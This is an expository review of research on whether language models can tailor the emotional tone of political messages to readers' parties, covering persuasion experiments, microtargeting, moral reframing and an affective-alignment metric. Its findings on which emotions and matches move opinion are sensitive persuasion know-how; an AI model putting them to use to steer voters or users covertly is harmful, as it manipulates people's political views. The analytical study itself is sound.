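# Emotional tailoring by language models: persuasion, manipulation and scale

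## What emotional tailoring is and how its effect is measured

Emotional tailoring means choosing the emotions a message expresses to suit its audience. Speakers did this long before computers, using a different tone in a union hall than at the chamber of commerce. In microtargeting, a campaign uses data about voters to send different messages to small groups or individuals. The practice became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used the Facebook data of 50 million voters to aim advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. People still had to write those advertisements, but since late 2022 large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have been able to do it. They write fluent text in whatever tone is requested, and producing a thousand versions of an argument costs little more than producing one.

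The worry is that a campaign could address Democrats in the tone of a Democrat and Republicans in the tone of a Republican, and win over more of both than any single message would. It is hard to establish whether matching the tone makes a message more persuasive, because most experiments change several features of the message at once and it is easy to compare the tailored message with the wrong baseline.

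### Tone, values, identity and facts

The emotional register of a text is the mix and strength of the emotions it expresses, such as anger, fear, hope or pride. It is distinct from the position the text argues for. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two statements that favour masks during the COVID-19 pandemic but express nearly opposite feelings. One presents each mask as a sign of love and respect for the community, and the other mourns the people who died because others did not wear them.

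A partisan register is the mix of emotions that one side's supporters typically express when they write about an issue. Studies of Twitter give some idea of these registers in the United States. In early pandemic tweets, *Emotion Regulation and Dynamics of Moral Concerns During the Early COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) found more surprise, anger and disgust among conservatives, and more sadness, pessimism and anticipation among liberals. In tweets about 21 mass shootings, *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media* (2019) found more sadness and positive feeling among Democrats, more fear and disgust among Republicans, and about equal anger in both groups.

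The emotions each party expresses change over time. Aroyehun (2026), in *Politics of Feelings*, scored eight emotions in 1.7 million speeches given in the US Congress between 1973 and 2024. Members of the majority party expressed less anger than members of the minority. Democratic anger peaked in the early 2000s and again around 2017, while Republican anger was higher from 2021 to 2024. With both parties combined, speeches about immigration were the angriest. Most emotions rose and fell together in the two parties, so the difference that a tailored message can exploit may be narrower than stereotypes suggest. Because these patterns change, a model trained on how angry Democrats sounded in 2017 may also be out of date.

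Tailoring can change four things about a message: its emotion, the moral values it appeals to, the apparent identity of its writer, and its choice of facts. *Mapping moral language on US presidential primary campaigns reveals rhetorical networks* found that Democratic candidates stressed the careful and just treatment of individuals, while Republican candidates stressed loyalty to the group and respect for hierarchy. The writer can appear to be a neighbour, a fellow Republican or a machine. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations between people and persuasive chatbots, and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. A tailored message with four more facts could therefore gain about a point for reasons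 unrelated to its tone.

The following pair of messages is a constructed example, about an imaginary town vote on a speed limit.

> There have been eleven crashes in three years on Mill Road, where our children walk to school. Each one leaves a sadness that does not lift. But this spring we can do something good. For $18,000, the town can lower the speed limit from 40 to 25, and families can look forward to the walk again. Vote yes on Measure 4.

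> There have been eleven crashes in three years on Mill Road, where our children walk to school. It is sickening, and it should make every one of us furious. The twelfth could come tomorrow morning. The town can lower the speed limit from 40 to 25 for $18,000, and families can stop dreading the walk. Vote yes on Measure 4.

The first message uses sadness and anticipation, which the Twitter studies found more often on the Democratic or liberal side. The second uses disgust, anger and fear, which at least one of them found more often on the Republican or conservative side. Both messages have the same position, crash count, price, underlying value (keeping children from harm) and implied writer (a local parent). Opening with "As a lifelong Republican" would change the identity, adding "In this town we look after our own" would bring in loyalty, and replacing the crash count with police response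 times would change the facts. The two messages still differ slightly in more than emotion, because anger needs a target and the second message hints that someone is to blame. Many Democrats would also write the second message, especially after losing an election.

Few experiments isolate the effect of tone. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, told OpenAI's GPT-4 to use a reader's attributes to choose its arguments, tone and style together. A real campaign would probably do the same, but combining them makes it impossible to tell how much the tone contributed.

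### How a persuasion experiment works

To test the Mill Road messages, researchers could recruit a few thousand people and ask each how strongly they agree with the lower limit on a scale from 0 to 100. They would then randomly assign each person to a message or to a control group that sees none, and ask the question again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the messages or from chance. The control group is needed because opinions drift and people do not answer the same question identically twice. The persuasive effect is the average difference in agreement between people who received a message and the control group.

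Some studies vary this design. Hackenburg and Margetts asked for opinions only afterwards and compared the groups, which is valid but usually less precise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked before and after, and had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic so that the effect of chatting itself would not count as persuasion. Their results are a useful benchmark. In text conversations, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters moved it by 8.3, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

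That last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. The experiments were also preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This makes it harder to try many comparisons and report only the most favorable one. Departures from the plan need not invalidate the results if the researchers disclose them, as Hackenburg and Margetts did when they added three background variables to their models.

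An average shift of five points could come from everyone moving five points or from one person in ten moving fifty, so it does not mean that 5% of people changed sides. Studies also use different units. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued for giving undocumented immigrants access to in-state college tuition. An index of support rose by 0.363 on a five-point scale, and the share of people who supported the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the rise on the index had shrunk to 0.206.

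Some studies ask people to rate how persuasive a message seems, which is easy to do but doesn't measure whether the message changes their minds. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities scored higher on such ratings. Chen and colleagues point to earlier research in which perceived and actual effectiveness rarely corresponded. The gap can be wide for emotional language. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites charity experiments in which an agent's emotional language and displayed personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change what people gave.

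### The persuasive effect and the tailoring gain

A tailored message can persuade people even if the tailoring adds nothing to its effect. The tailoring gain is the persuasive effect of the tailored message minus that of a generic message, which is written to persuade anybody and uses no data about the reader.

Hackenburg and Margetts randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to receive no message, a generic message from GPT-4, one tailored to their own attributes, or one tailored to false attributes. Across four issues, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 points, the tailored ones by 4.83 and the mis-tailored ones by 3.12. On support for NATO, the figures were 8.37, 5.62 and 0.96. The apparent effect of tailoring therefore depends on the comparison, since tailored messages moved opinion more than no message or mis-tailored messages did, but less than generic ones.

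| Comparison | All four issues | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored against no message (persuasive effect) | +4.83 | +5.62 |
| Tailored against mis-tailored | +1.71 | +4.66 |
| Tailored against generic (tailoring gain) | −1.37 | −2.75 |

In the middle row, on NATO, the generic message beat both the correctly matched message and the mismatched one. The matched message beat the mismatched one by almost five points, a statistically significant difference, but this was because mismatching hurt, not because matching helped. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar effect in appeals for donations. Messages personalised for the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one.

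The overall gain of −1.37 is not statistically distinguishable from zero (P = 0.226, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a fifth of the time). Working back from that P value gives a rough 95% interval of −3.6 to +0.9, which leaves ample room for a real benefit of half a point. In the much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 British participants, giving the chatbot information about the person it was talking to added 0.43 points, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64. That gain is real but small compared with the persuasive effect of a whole conversation, which was around ten points. It is also little evidence about tone, because the study tested personalisation in general, using people's prior opinions and reasons and, in some versions, their demographics.

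Good tailoring should never do worse than a generic message, because a sender who can tailor can also choose not to, so a negative gain would be strange as a general rule. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, argue similarly that the disappointing results may show only that nobody yet knows how to personalise well. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their own experiment does not show personalisation to be ineffective. This is fair, though after several large trials the burden of proof has shifted somewhat towards those who expect a big effect.

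### What must hold for tailoring to matter at scale

Even a solid gain in a survey would change little in an election unless several other conditions also held. Later sections examine whether they do.

| Step | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. The sender learns or guesses the reader's politics | Tailored persuasion in campaigns, forums and everyday chatbots |
| 2. The model writes convincingly in that side's register | Whether language models can write in a partisan's emotional register |
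| 3. The match adds persuasion | Similarity, emotional matching and targeting in human-written messages; GPT-4 writing as a Democrat or a Republican; Tailored against generic AI messages; Emotional appeals against facts, in attitudes and in action |
| 4. The message reaches people who attend to it | Tailored persuasion in campaigns, forums and everyday chatbots |
| 5. Neither readers nor rivals expose it | Whether readers and software can detect tailoring, and whether warnings help; Disclosure rules and bans in law and company policy |

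Whether successful tailoring would count as manipulation is a separate matter, for the section on that subject, and the conclusion puts the links together.

The information needed for step 1 looks easy to get. Hackenburg and Margetts picked their attributes partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases, and *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that a language model can infer political preferences from a single tweet. But mis-tailored messages fell about 3.1 points short of generic ones. If a right guess gains 0.43 points and a wrong one loses 3.1, the sender has to guess right about 88% of the time to break even. The two numbers come from different experiments, one with single messages and one with conversations, so the threshold is only illustrative. Affective alignment measures step 2 by scoring how closely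 the emotions and moral sentiments in a model's text match those of a human group.

Step 4 is where laboratory results most overstate how well the technology works. Survey participants are paid to read the message, while voters mostly scroll past it. Chen and colleagues therefore separate receiving a message from accepting it. Including the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, which were much easier to scale up. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a follow-up with 19,145 participants, found that newer models outperform standard campaign advertisements. This makes acceptance more likely once people read a message, but doesn't solve the problem of getting them to read it.

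*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while hardly any messages are tens of times more persuasive than average. If one recipient in ten reads a message, a gain of 0.43 points among readers averages 0.043 points across everyone who was sent it. Doubling the readership doubles the total persuasive effect, while a 0.43-point gain among readers increases it by perhaps a twentieth.

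The evidence is mixed on whether warning people about persuasion weakens it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a warning that the model was biased against the reader's party cut persuasion by 28%. But in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, by Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), personality-tailored political advertisements kept their persuasive advantage even with pop-up warnings.

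## Similarity, emotional matching and targeting in human-written messages

Psychologists tailored messages by hand for decades before machines could do it. They use the term "message matching" for fitting a message to a trait, value or mood of its reader to make it more persuasive. On average, it seems to work. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, pooled 702 experiments that matched messages to people's goals, values and other motives, and found a clear benefit.

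"Matching" can refer to many things, from a stranger claiming to share your birthday to a Facebook advertisement aimed at extraverts. These work for different reasons, when they work at all, so a result about one is weak evidence about another. Most of the classic experiments did not test the match discussed here, between a message and the emotional register typical of the reader's party.

### The similarity effect

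People tend to like those who resemble them. In the early 1960s the psychologist Donn Byrne showed students an attitude questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly filled in, and the students liked the stranger more when the answers agreed with their own. People also tend to be persuaded more by a source that seems like them, which is called the similarity effect.

Even a trivial resemblance can make people more likely to agree to a request. In *What a Coincidence!* (2004), Burger, Messian and colleagues seated each female participant next to an assistant who posed as another participant. The assistant peeked at the participant's date of birth and, in half of the sessions, claimed to have the same birthday. In the corridor afterwards, the assistant asked the participant to review an eight-page essay. About 62% of participants agreed when they seemed to share a birthday with the assistant,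 compared with about 34% when they did not.

In a second experiment, a woman collected money for a severely ill girl. Participants gave more when the collector's name badge showed their own first name, but not when the girl shared their name. If the same holds for text, a message that seems to come from someone like the reader will be more persuasive than a message about people like the reader.

In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that their fingerprints were "type E", like the assistant's. A large majority of those who believed that only 2% of people have this type agreed to read the essay. Among those who believed that 80% do, about half agreed, which was not significantly more than in a control group.

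It is hard to know what these experiments predict for politics. Tens of millions of Americans are Democrats, so sharing a party with a writer is closer to sharing the common fingerprint than the rare one. But party, unlike a fingerprint, is a real clue to what someone believes. The experiments also measured whether participants would do a favour for someone they had to refuse face to face, rather than whether they changed their opinions.

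Whether similarity helps one person persuade another depends on what they have in common. Simons, Berkowitz and Moyer (1970), in *Similarity, Credibility, and Attitude Change*, reviewed the early experiments and gave more weight to similarities that bear on the topic than to those that do not. In a field experiment by Brock (1965), the relevant similarity was the amount of paint used. Salesmen in a paint department tried to persuade customers to buy a paint at a different price from the one they had chosen. They told some customers that they had recently used about as much paint as the customer was buying, and others that they had used twenty times as much. The salesmen changed more customers' minds when they claimed to have used a similar amount, even though the larger amount suggested more experience of painting.

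On a question like the Mill Road speed limit, a reader could reasonably give weight to a writer whose children walk that road. On the narrower question of whether lower limits reduce crashes, the same reader might prefer a traffic engineer. The fact that a writer shares the reader's anger is a less obvious reason to give their view weight on either question.

In this older research, the closest thing to matching someone's tone is imitating their words. In *Mimicry for Money* (2003), van Baaren, Holland and colleagues found that restaurant staff received larger tips when they repeated customers' orders in the customers' own words. Later work found that shop assistants who copied their customers sold more, and that copying works even with the words in a different order, if the meaning stays the same. These findings suggest that sounding like the reader could help a writer persuade. However,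 a waiter copies one particular customer, while a writer who uses a partisan register copies an average of millions of people, so a Republican who writes calmly about taxes may not recognise himself in the typical Republican tone.

### Matching the reader's mood

The best-developed theory of emotional matching is based on how emotions change people's expectations. Earlier studies had found that people in a bad mood think bad events are more likely. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) showed that this bias depends on the specific emotion, not just on whether it is unpleasant. Sadness makes sad events seem more likely, and anger does the same for infuriating events.

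In *Discrete Emotions and Persuasion*, DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2004) made participants sad or angry, then gave them a message in favour of a tax increase. One version described sad consequences of not raising the tax, and the other described infuriating ones. Each version was more persuasive when it matched the reader's emotion.

The force of an argument like "unless this passes, something terrible will happen" depends on how terrible the outcome is and how likely the reader thinks it is. A matching mood makes the outcome seem more likely. If a reader in a neutral mood puts the chance of a death on Mill Road next year at 30%, and a sad reader puts it at 40%, the expected harm is a third greater for the sad reader, even though both have the same facts. DeSteno and colleagues found that changed expectations accounted for the persuasion. They also found the matching effect mainly in people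 who enjoy thinking, which makes sense if it works by altering how people weigh arguments.

This is probably the strongest reason to think that emotional tailoring could work, but applying it to partisan registers requires an extra assumption. The researchers created the mood minutes before the message, whereas a campaign that knows a reader's party does not know the reader's mood. After mass shootings, Democrats on Twitter expressed more sadness than Republicans did, but a Democrat reading about a speed limit may not be sad. The mechanism would help a partisan register only to the extent that readers feel, as they read, what writers on their side typically express. That seems plausible in the week after a lost election, but it is a guess in an ordinary week.

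How closely people read also matters. *Emotion and persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2015) reviews the evidence using the elaboration likelihood model, in which persuasion works by different routes depending on how much people think about the message. In one experiment it describes, happy or sad people read a happy or a sad story and rated it highest when its mood matched theirs. Sad readers could take their sadness as evidence that the sad story was effective. But the experiment measured ratings of a story, and people can admire a story without changing their opinion on an issue.

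People who are barely thinking, by contrast, mostly carry over whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, so good feelings help whatever accompanies them and bad feelings hurt it. Petty and colleagues showed this with an advertisement for a pen, placed in either a funny or a neutral television programme. Viewers liked the pen more after the funny programme. Those who expected to choose a free pen later also had more favourable thoughts about it, which explained why they liked it more. For those who expected to choose coffee instead, the good mood made the pen more appealing without changing their thoughts about it. A gloomy tone in a political post should therefore count against the proposal when people are just scrolling past, even if they are gloomy themselves. The matching effect in the tax experiment requires readers to weigh the consequences.

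Other studies match the message to the basis of an existing opinion, which can be mostly feelings or mostly beliefs. Fabrigar and Petty (1999) gave people new attitudes based on either feeling or information, for instance by letting them taste a drink or by telling them about it, and then tried to change those attitudes with an emotional or a factual appeal. Emotional appeals worked better against attitudes based on feeling than against those based on information. Earlier experiments had disagreed, with some finding that the mismatched appeal worked better.

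Experience may explain part of the disagreement. In an experiment with puzzles, people who had played them only once and were focusing on their feelings responded more to an emotional message, while people who had played five times responded more to an informational one. If that generalises, it is a problem for political tailoring, because most voters have heard the arguments about abortion or immigration far more than five times. They may have a ready answer to an appeal that targets the part of their opinion they are used to defending.

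### Fear, anger and enthusiasm in political messages

An emotional tone can persuade without matching the reader, so its separate effect has to be known before any persuasion is credited to the match. Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, ran one of the cleaner tests of this effect. He recruited 286 people in Massachusetts during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor and showed them campaign advertisements inside a news broadcast. A positive script ran either plainly or with uplifting music and bright images of children. A negative script ran either plainly or with tense music and grainy images of violence. The words stayed the same within each pair, so any difference came from the emotional cues.

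Enthusiasm made viewers more interested in the campaign and more willing to vote, and it strengthened their existing preference. Fear made viewers rely less on their prior preference and moved some of them towards the advertisement's sponsor. So enthusiasm was mainly good for mobilising existing supporters, while fear was better at changing minds.

A campaign could use this result to tailor its messages, appealing to enthusiasm in its own supporters and to fear in everybody else. This differs from matching a partisan register, because a Republican candidate would try to frighten Democrats whether or not Democrats usually write in a frightened tone.

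Fear is not always the most persuasive emotion. Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions and Policy Views*, compared fear with anger in videos about climate change. Both videos showed people trapped in California wildfires, but the anger video also blamed the electricity company PG&E for failing to replace ageing hardware and the government for protecting the company. The anger video strengthened belief in human-caused climate change, support for climate policy and willingness to change one's own behaviour. The fear video had no significant effect on any of these.

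This comparison isolates the effect of emotion less well than Brader's, because the anger video also identified a culprit and added facts. As with the second Mill Road message, it is hard to provoke anger without hinting at who is to blame.

Algan and colleagues avoided part of this problem in another experiment, with 3,800 Americans in November 2024. Their negative videos, again about wildfires and corruption, were unrelated to most of the policies they then asked about. Viewers became more supportive of trade protection, restrictive immigration policy and redistribution. Because negative emotion moved them rightward on immigration but leftward on redistribution, a campaign cannot assume that it will favour its side.

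Their Twitter data also weaken the idea that each party has a distinct emotional register. Among users who often retweeted the official party accounts, anger made up nearly 90% of recent emotional tweets on the Republican side and about 70% on the Democratic side. These users are unusually committed partisans, but if anger is the dominant emotion on both sides, readers can hardly tell a writer's party from an angry message.

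A source's anger also changes how carefully people read. In five experiments, *Angry expressions induce extensive processing of persuasive appeals* found that readers distinguished strong arguments from weak ones when the source expressed anger, but responded about equally to both when the source expressed other emotions. An angry tone would therefore help a campaign with strong arguments but draw attention to weak ones. People also tend to think less of something when someone is angry at it, and more of it when someone is angry at their low opinion of it.

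Finally, *Exploring the framing effects of emotion* (Nabi, 2003) found that fear and anger about a problem can bring different information to mind and lead people to prefer different policies, though perhaps only on some issues. If a town writes the angry version of the Mill Road message, its readers may want something that isn't on the ballot, such as heavier fines for speeding drivers.

### Moral reframing

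Moral reframing means arguing for a position from moral values that the reader's political side holds. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) first asked people to write arguments that would convince the other side. People mostly argued from their own moral values. Fewer than one in ten liberals writing in favour of same-sex marriage appealed to values that conservatives tend to stress, and conservatives arguing to make English the official language were no better at appealing to liberal values.

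Feinberg and Willer then wrote the kind of arguments their participants had not written, ones that appealed to the readers' own moral values. Liberals usually hear military spending defended on grounds of national strength and loyalty, but they supported it more after reading that the armed forces help poor and minority Americans get ahead. Conservatives supported universal health care more after reading that uninsured people spread disease, an argument about purity, than after reading an argument about fairness. *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer's 2019 review, reports similar results on other issues, including the environment.

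The theory offers an appealing explanation based on values rather than emotional register. A reader who rejects military spending as a conservative cause may be rejecting the values that usually come with it, and an argument based on other values removes that obstacle. But the health care messages differ in their facts as well as their values, since one is about infection and the other about access to care, and they probably differ in emotion too. A passage about disease is likely to provoke disgust, which one of the Twitter studies found more often among conservatives. This design makes it hard to rule out disgust, rather than purity, as the cause of the result.

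Later results are mixed. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, point to experiments by Luttrell and Trentadue (2024) that found smaller and less consistent effects. They also cite an older study in which supposedly mismatched moral appeals did about as well as neutral ones, and sometimes better. They suggest that liberal and conservative values are not really opposites. Many conservatives care about fairness roughly as much as about loyalty, so they have no reason to object to a fairness argument. Liberals distinguish more sharply between the two sets of values, and Luttrell and Trentadue found tentative signs that mismatched appeals repel liberals but not conservatives.

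In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to role-play as a partisan, adopting a party's language and beliefs. They expected both the similarity effect and moral reframing to make it more persuasive.

### How much matching adds on average

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. The average effect was a correlation of r = .20 (95% confidence interval .18 to .22), where 0 would mean that matching made no difference. An r of .20 means that people who received the matched message scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than people who received the comparison message (a standard deviation is the typical distance of one person's score from the average).

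The choice of comparison message changes the answer a good deal.

| Matched message compared with | Average r |
|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the reader's motives | .30 |
| A mismatched message that the reviewers could not classify further | .28 |
| A message unrelated to the reader's motives | .19 |
| A generic message | .17 |
| A message that mixes several appeals | .17 |
| A message that matches more weakly | .16 |

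The generic row gives the gain from tailoring, which is very large if taken at face value. A correlation of .17 is about 0.35 standard deviations, which would be nearly 9 points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale if the standard deviation were 25 points. In the large British study of chatbots, personalisation added only 0.43 points.

Several factors probably explain the gap. The pooled experiments cover all kinds of behaviour, and matching worked better for consumer products than for health. It also worked better when experimenters manipulated the characteristic they matched to (.22), as in the tax experiment with sad and angry readers, than when they measured it (.17) or inferred it from something else (.14). A campaign that looks up a voter's party and infers the voter's feelings falls into the last group. This review also excluded matching to characteristics such as age or specific beliefs, for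 which other reviews have usually found average effects below .10. Choices of message design in general typically have effects of about that size.

The studies averaged about 294 participants, which is another reason for caution. In a simple two-group experiment of that size, a difference would have to reach almost 6 points to be statistically significant. Such a study cannot detect a gain of half a point, and any significant gain it does find is likely to be an overestimate. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little publication bias overall. However, many of the interaction effects, the usual statistical test of whether the better message depends on the reader, were close to the threshold of significance, so this part of the literature may be inflated.

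The effects also vary widely around the average. The reviewers calculated prediction intervals, which give the range in which the effect in a new study is likely to fall. Most ran from −.20 or lower to above .50. The reviewers estimated that about one matching effect in ten is −.20 or lower, which means the match does real damage.

Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder's 2025 experiments explain why matching looks so effective when a matched message is compared with a conflicting one. In the political experiment, 1,101 Americans saw one of three advertisements for an invented charity that wanted to cut crime and improve relations with the police. One advertisement had liberal goals and imagery, such as education for people with criminal records, another had conservative ones, such as neighbourhood watch groups, and the third was politically neutral. The text of each advertisement also described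 its goals in political terms.

Moderate liberals liked the charity only 0.07 standard deviations more after the liberal advertisement than after the neutral one, but 1.05 less after the conservative one. Based on the published regression, moderate conservatives liked it about 0.07 more after the conservative advertisement and about 0.60 less after the liberal one. Only people near the ends of the political scale responded significantly better to their own side's advertisement than to the neutral one. Across most of the scale, the neutral advertisement was the best or statistically tied with the matching one.

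Without the neutral advertisement for comparison, these results would have looked like strong evidence for matching. The conflicting advertisement also raised people's intentions to act against the charity, for example by discouraging a friend from volunteering.

On these numbers, a sender who picks between the two partisan versions for a moderate liberal must choose correctly about 94% of the time to equal the neutral message. That is a harsh test, because the advertisements openly varied goals, values and political identity together. Versions that differed only in emotion would probably gain less and lose less. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder expect smaller penalties in moral reframing, where the political signals are weaker.

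### Microtargeting before language models

Microtargeting can beat a single message only if different people respond best to different messages. For example, an audience might be half Democrats and half Republicans, with two messages available for the same policy. Message A moves Democrats by 6 points and Republicans by 2, while message B moves Democrats by 3 and Republicans by 5. Either message averages 4 points if everyone receives it. Sending A to Democrats and B to Republicans averages 5.5, a gain of 1.5 points.

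Now suppose that A moves Democrats by 6 and Republicans by 5, while B moves both by 4. The two groups still respond differently to A, but A is the better message for both, so targeting adds nothing. Targeting helps only when the messages rank differently in different groups. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) give reason to doubt that the ranking often changes much. In 59 experiments with political advertisements, they found small effects that varied little with the message, the sender or the viewer.

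The most famous evidence for targeting comes from commercial advertising, not politics. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers inferred users' personalities from the pages they had "liked". For a beauty retailer, they wrote one advertisement for extraverts ("Dance like no one's watching") and one for introverts ("Beauty doesn't have to shout"), and showed both to audiences of each type. Across the campaigns, matching advertisements to personality produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

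Those percentages start from a very low base. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. It compared matched ads with mismatched ones, so it cannot show whether tailoring improves on an untailored ad. Only the third campaign, for a puzzle game, used the company's standard ad as the baseline, and the advantage there was smaller.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Matz and colleagues chose the audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's software chose who in that audience saw it, and the software tends to show advertisements to people who seem likely to respond. The introverts who saw the extravert advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the introvert advertisement. Matz and colleagues replied that the software was very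 unlikely to have produced the pattern they found. They may well be right, but they could not rule it out by assigning people to advertisements at random, because the platform did not offer that option.

*Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) tested how voters respond to political candidates who pander to particular groups. Voters rarely preferred an appeal to their own group over a broad one. Voters outside the group who saw the appeal by mistake punished the candidate enough to cancel any benefit.

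Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) gave targeting a more favorable test in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They showed a range of policy advertisements to randomly chosen people and measured the effects. They then used machine learning, rather than a theory about what suits whom, to predict which advertisement would work best on each kind of viewer, and tested the predictions on new people. They compared targeting with a demanding baseline, showing everyone the advertisement that had done best overall, and an easy one, showing an advertisement picked at random.

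The targeted strategy beat these alternatives by an average of 70% or more when all the advertisements argued for the same policy, though most of the advantage appeared on one of the two policies. Targeting on more than one characteristic of the viewer gave no detectable improvement over targeting on one. The advantage was more limited when targeting was used to choose which policy to talk about.

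This experiment is the best case for microtargeting in the older literature, though its method was quite different from Cambridge Analytica's. A campaign may need only one ordinary fact about a voter, plus good measurements of how each message performs. If the best single advertisement moves opinion by 2 points, a 70% improvement adds another 1.4 points. The experiment also suggests why GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its generic ones. Tappin and colleagues chose messages using data on what had worked on similar people, and GPT-4 had no such data.

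### When a match backfires

Most researchers have concluded that matching helps persuasion, but *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) also analyses cases in which it made messages less effective. This can happen when a match draws attention to a poor argument. Wheeler, Petty and Bizer (2005) advertised a video recorder in terms that suited either extraverts or introverts, and gave either strong or weak reasons to buy it. Matching the reader's personality helped when the reasons were strong but hurt when they were weak, because people read the matched version more carefully and noticed how weak the reasons were.

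Readers may also notice that someone has tailored a message to them. In *Getting Too Personal*, White, Zahay and colleagues (2008) found that people resisted highly personalised marketing emails unless the sender gave a reason for using the personal details. An email that mentions your street, your employer and your last purchase can make you wonder how the sender knew. Emotional tailoring is harder to notice because an angry message contains no private information, and a reader who has seen only the angry version has no particular reason to suspect that a hopeful one exists. Even readers who notice may be persuaded, as in Carrella and colleagues' tests of pop-up warnings.

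A match can also be false, either because the sender's data are wrong or because they are correct about a fact that means something different to the reader. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder give the example of a message that appeals to the official citizenship of someone who belongs to a separatist movement. The appeal is insulting even though the data are accurate. They also cite evidence that messages tailored to ethnicity become less effective as people identify with other groups. Party registration has the same weakness. A lifelong Republican who has come to dislike the way Republicans talk is still listed as a Republican in the voter file, and a message in the party's typical tone would be likely to annoy them.

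## Whether language models can write in a partisan's emotional register

To address each party in its own tone, a campaign needs a model that can write in that tone and a way to tell which party each reader belongs to. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly on models that newer ones have since surpassed. The text tends to be too cheerful when a prompt names only a party, and it can turn into a caricature when the prompt adds real posts by a partisan.

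### How affective alignment works

The most systematic measurement of partisan emotion in model text is a 2024 comparison by He and colleagues of tweets by 36 language models with tweets by American liberals and conservatives. The human tweets came from two collections, about 9 million on COVID-19 and about 12 million on abortion, most of them from 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. The researchers classed users as liberal or conservative by the news sites they linked to. They split the two subjects into 50 narrower topics, such as mask mandates, and dropped those with fewer than 1,000 tweets from either side. Each model then wrote 2,000 tweets on every remaining topic.

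The models wrote tweets about each topic, either from default prompts that specified no viewpoint or from steered prompts that specified a liberal or conservative one. Two classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories, scored all the tweets for eleven emotions and for moral sentiments such as care and loyalty. Averaging the scores gave each model and each side an emotional profile on each topic.

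Affective alignment measures how similar two such profiles are. For a model and a human group, over n topics, it is

S = (1/n) × Σ [1 − JSD(model's profile on topic i, group's profile on topic i)]

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, S runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Here is an invented case with one topic and three emotions.

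| | Anger | Sadness | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Liberals | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Model | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The comparison between the model and the conservatives starts with the average of their two profiles, which is 40% anger, 20% sadness and 40% optimism. Each emotion contributes the conservatives' share multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by the average share. Anger contributes 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4) = 0.351, sadness contributes nothing because the two profiles agree on it, and optimism contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) = −0.2, for a total of 0.151. The model's total is the same, because its anger and optimism shares are the conservatives' swapped. The distance is the square root of the average of the two totals, or 0.389, and the alignment is 1 − 0.389 = 0.61.

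The same steps give 0.65 for the model and the liberals, and 0.80 for the liberals and the conservatives. This imaginary model is slightly closer to the liberals, but the two human groups resemble each other more than the model resembles either.

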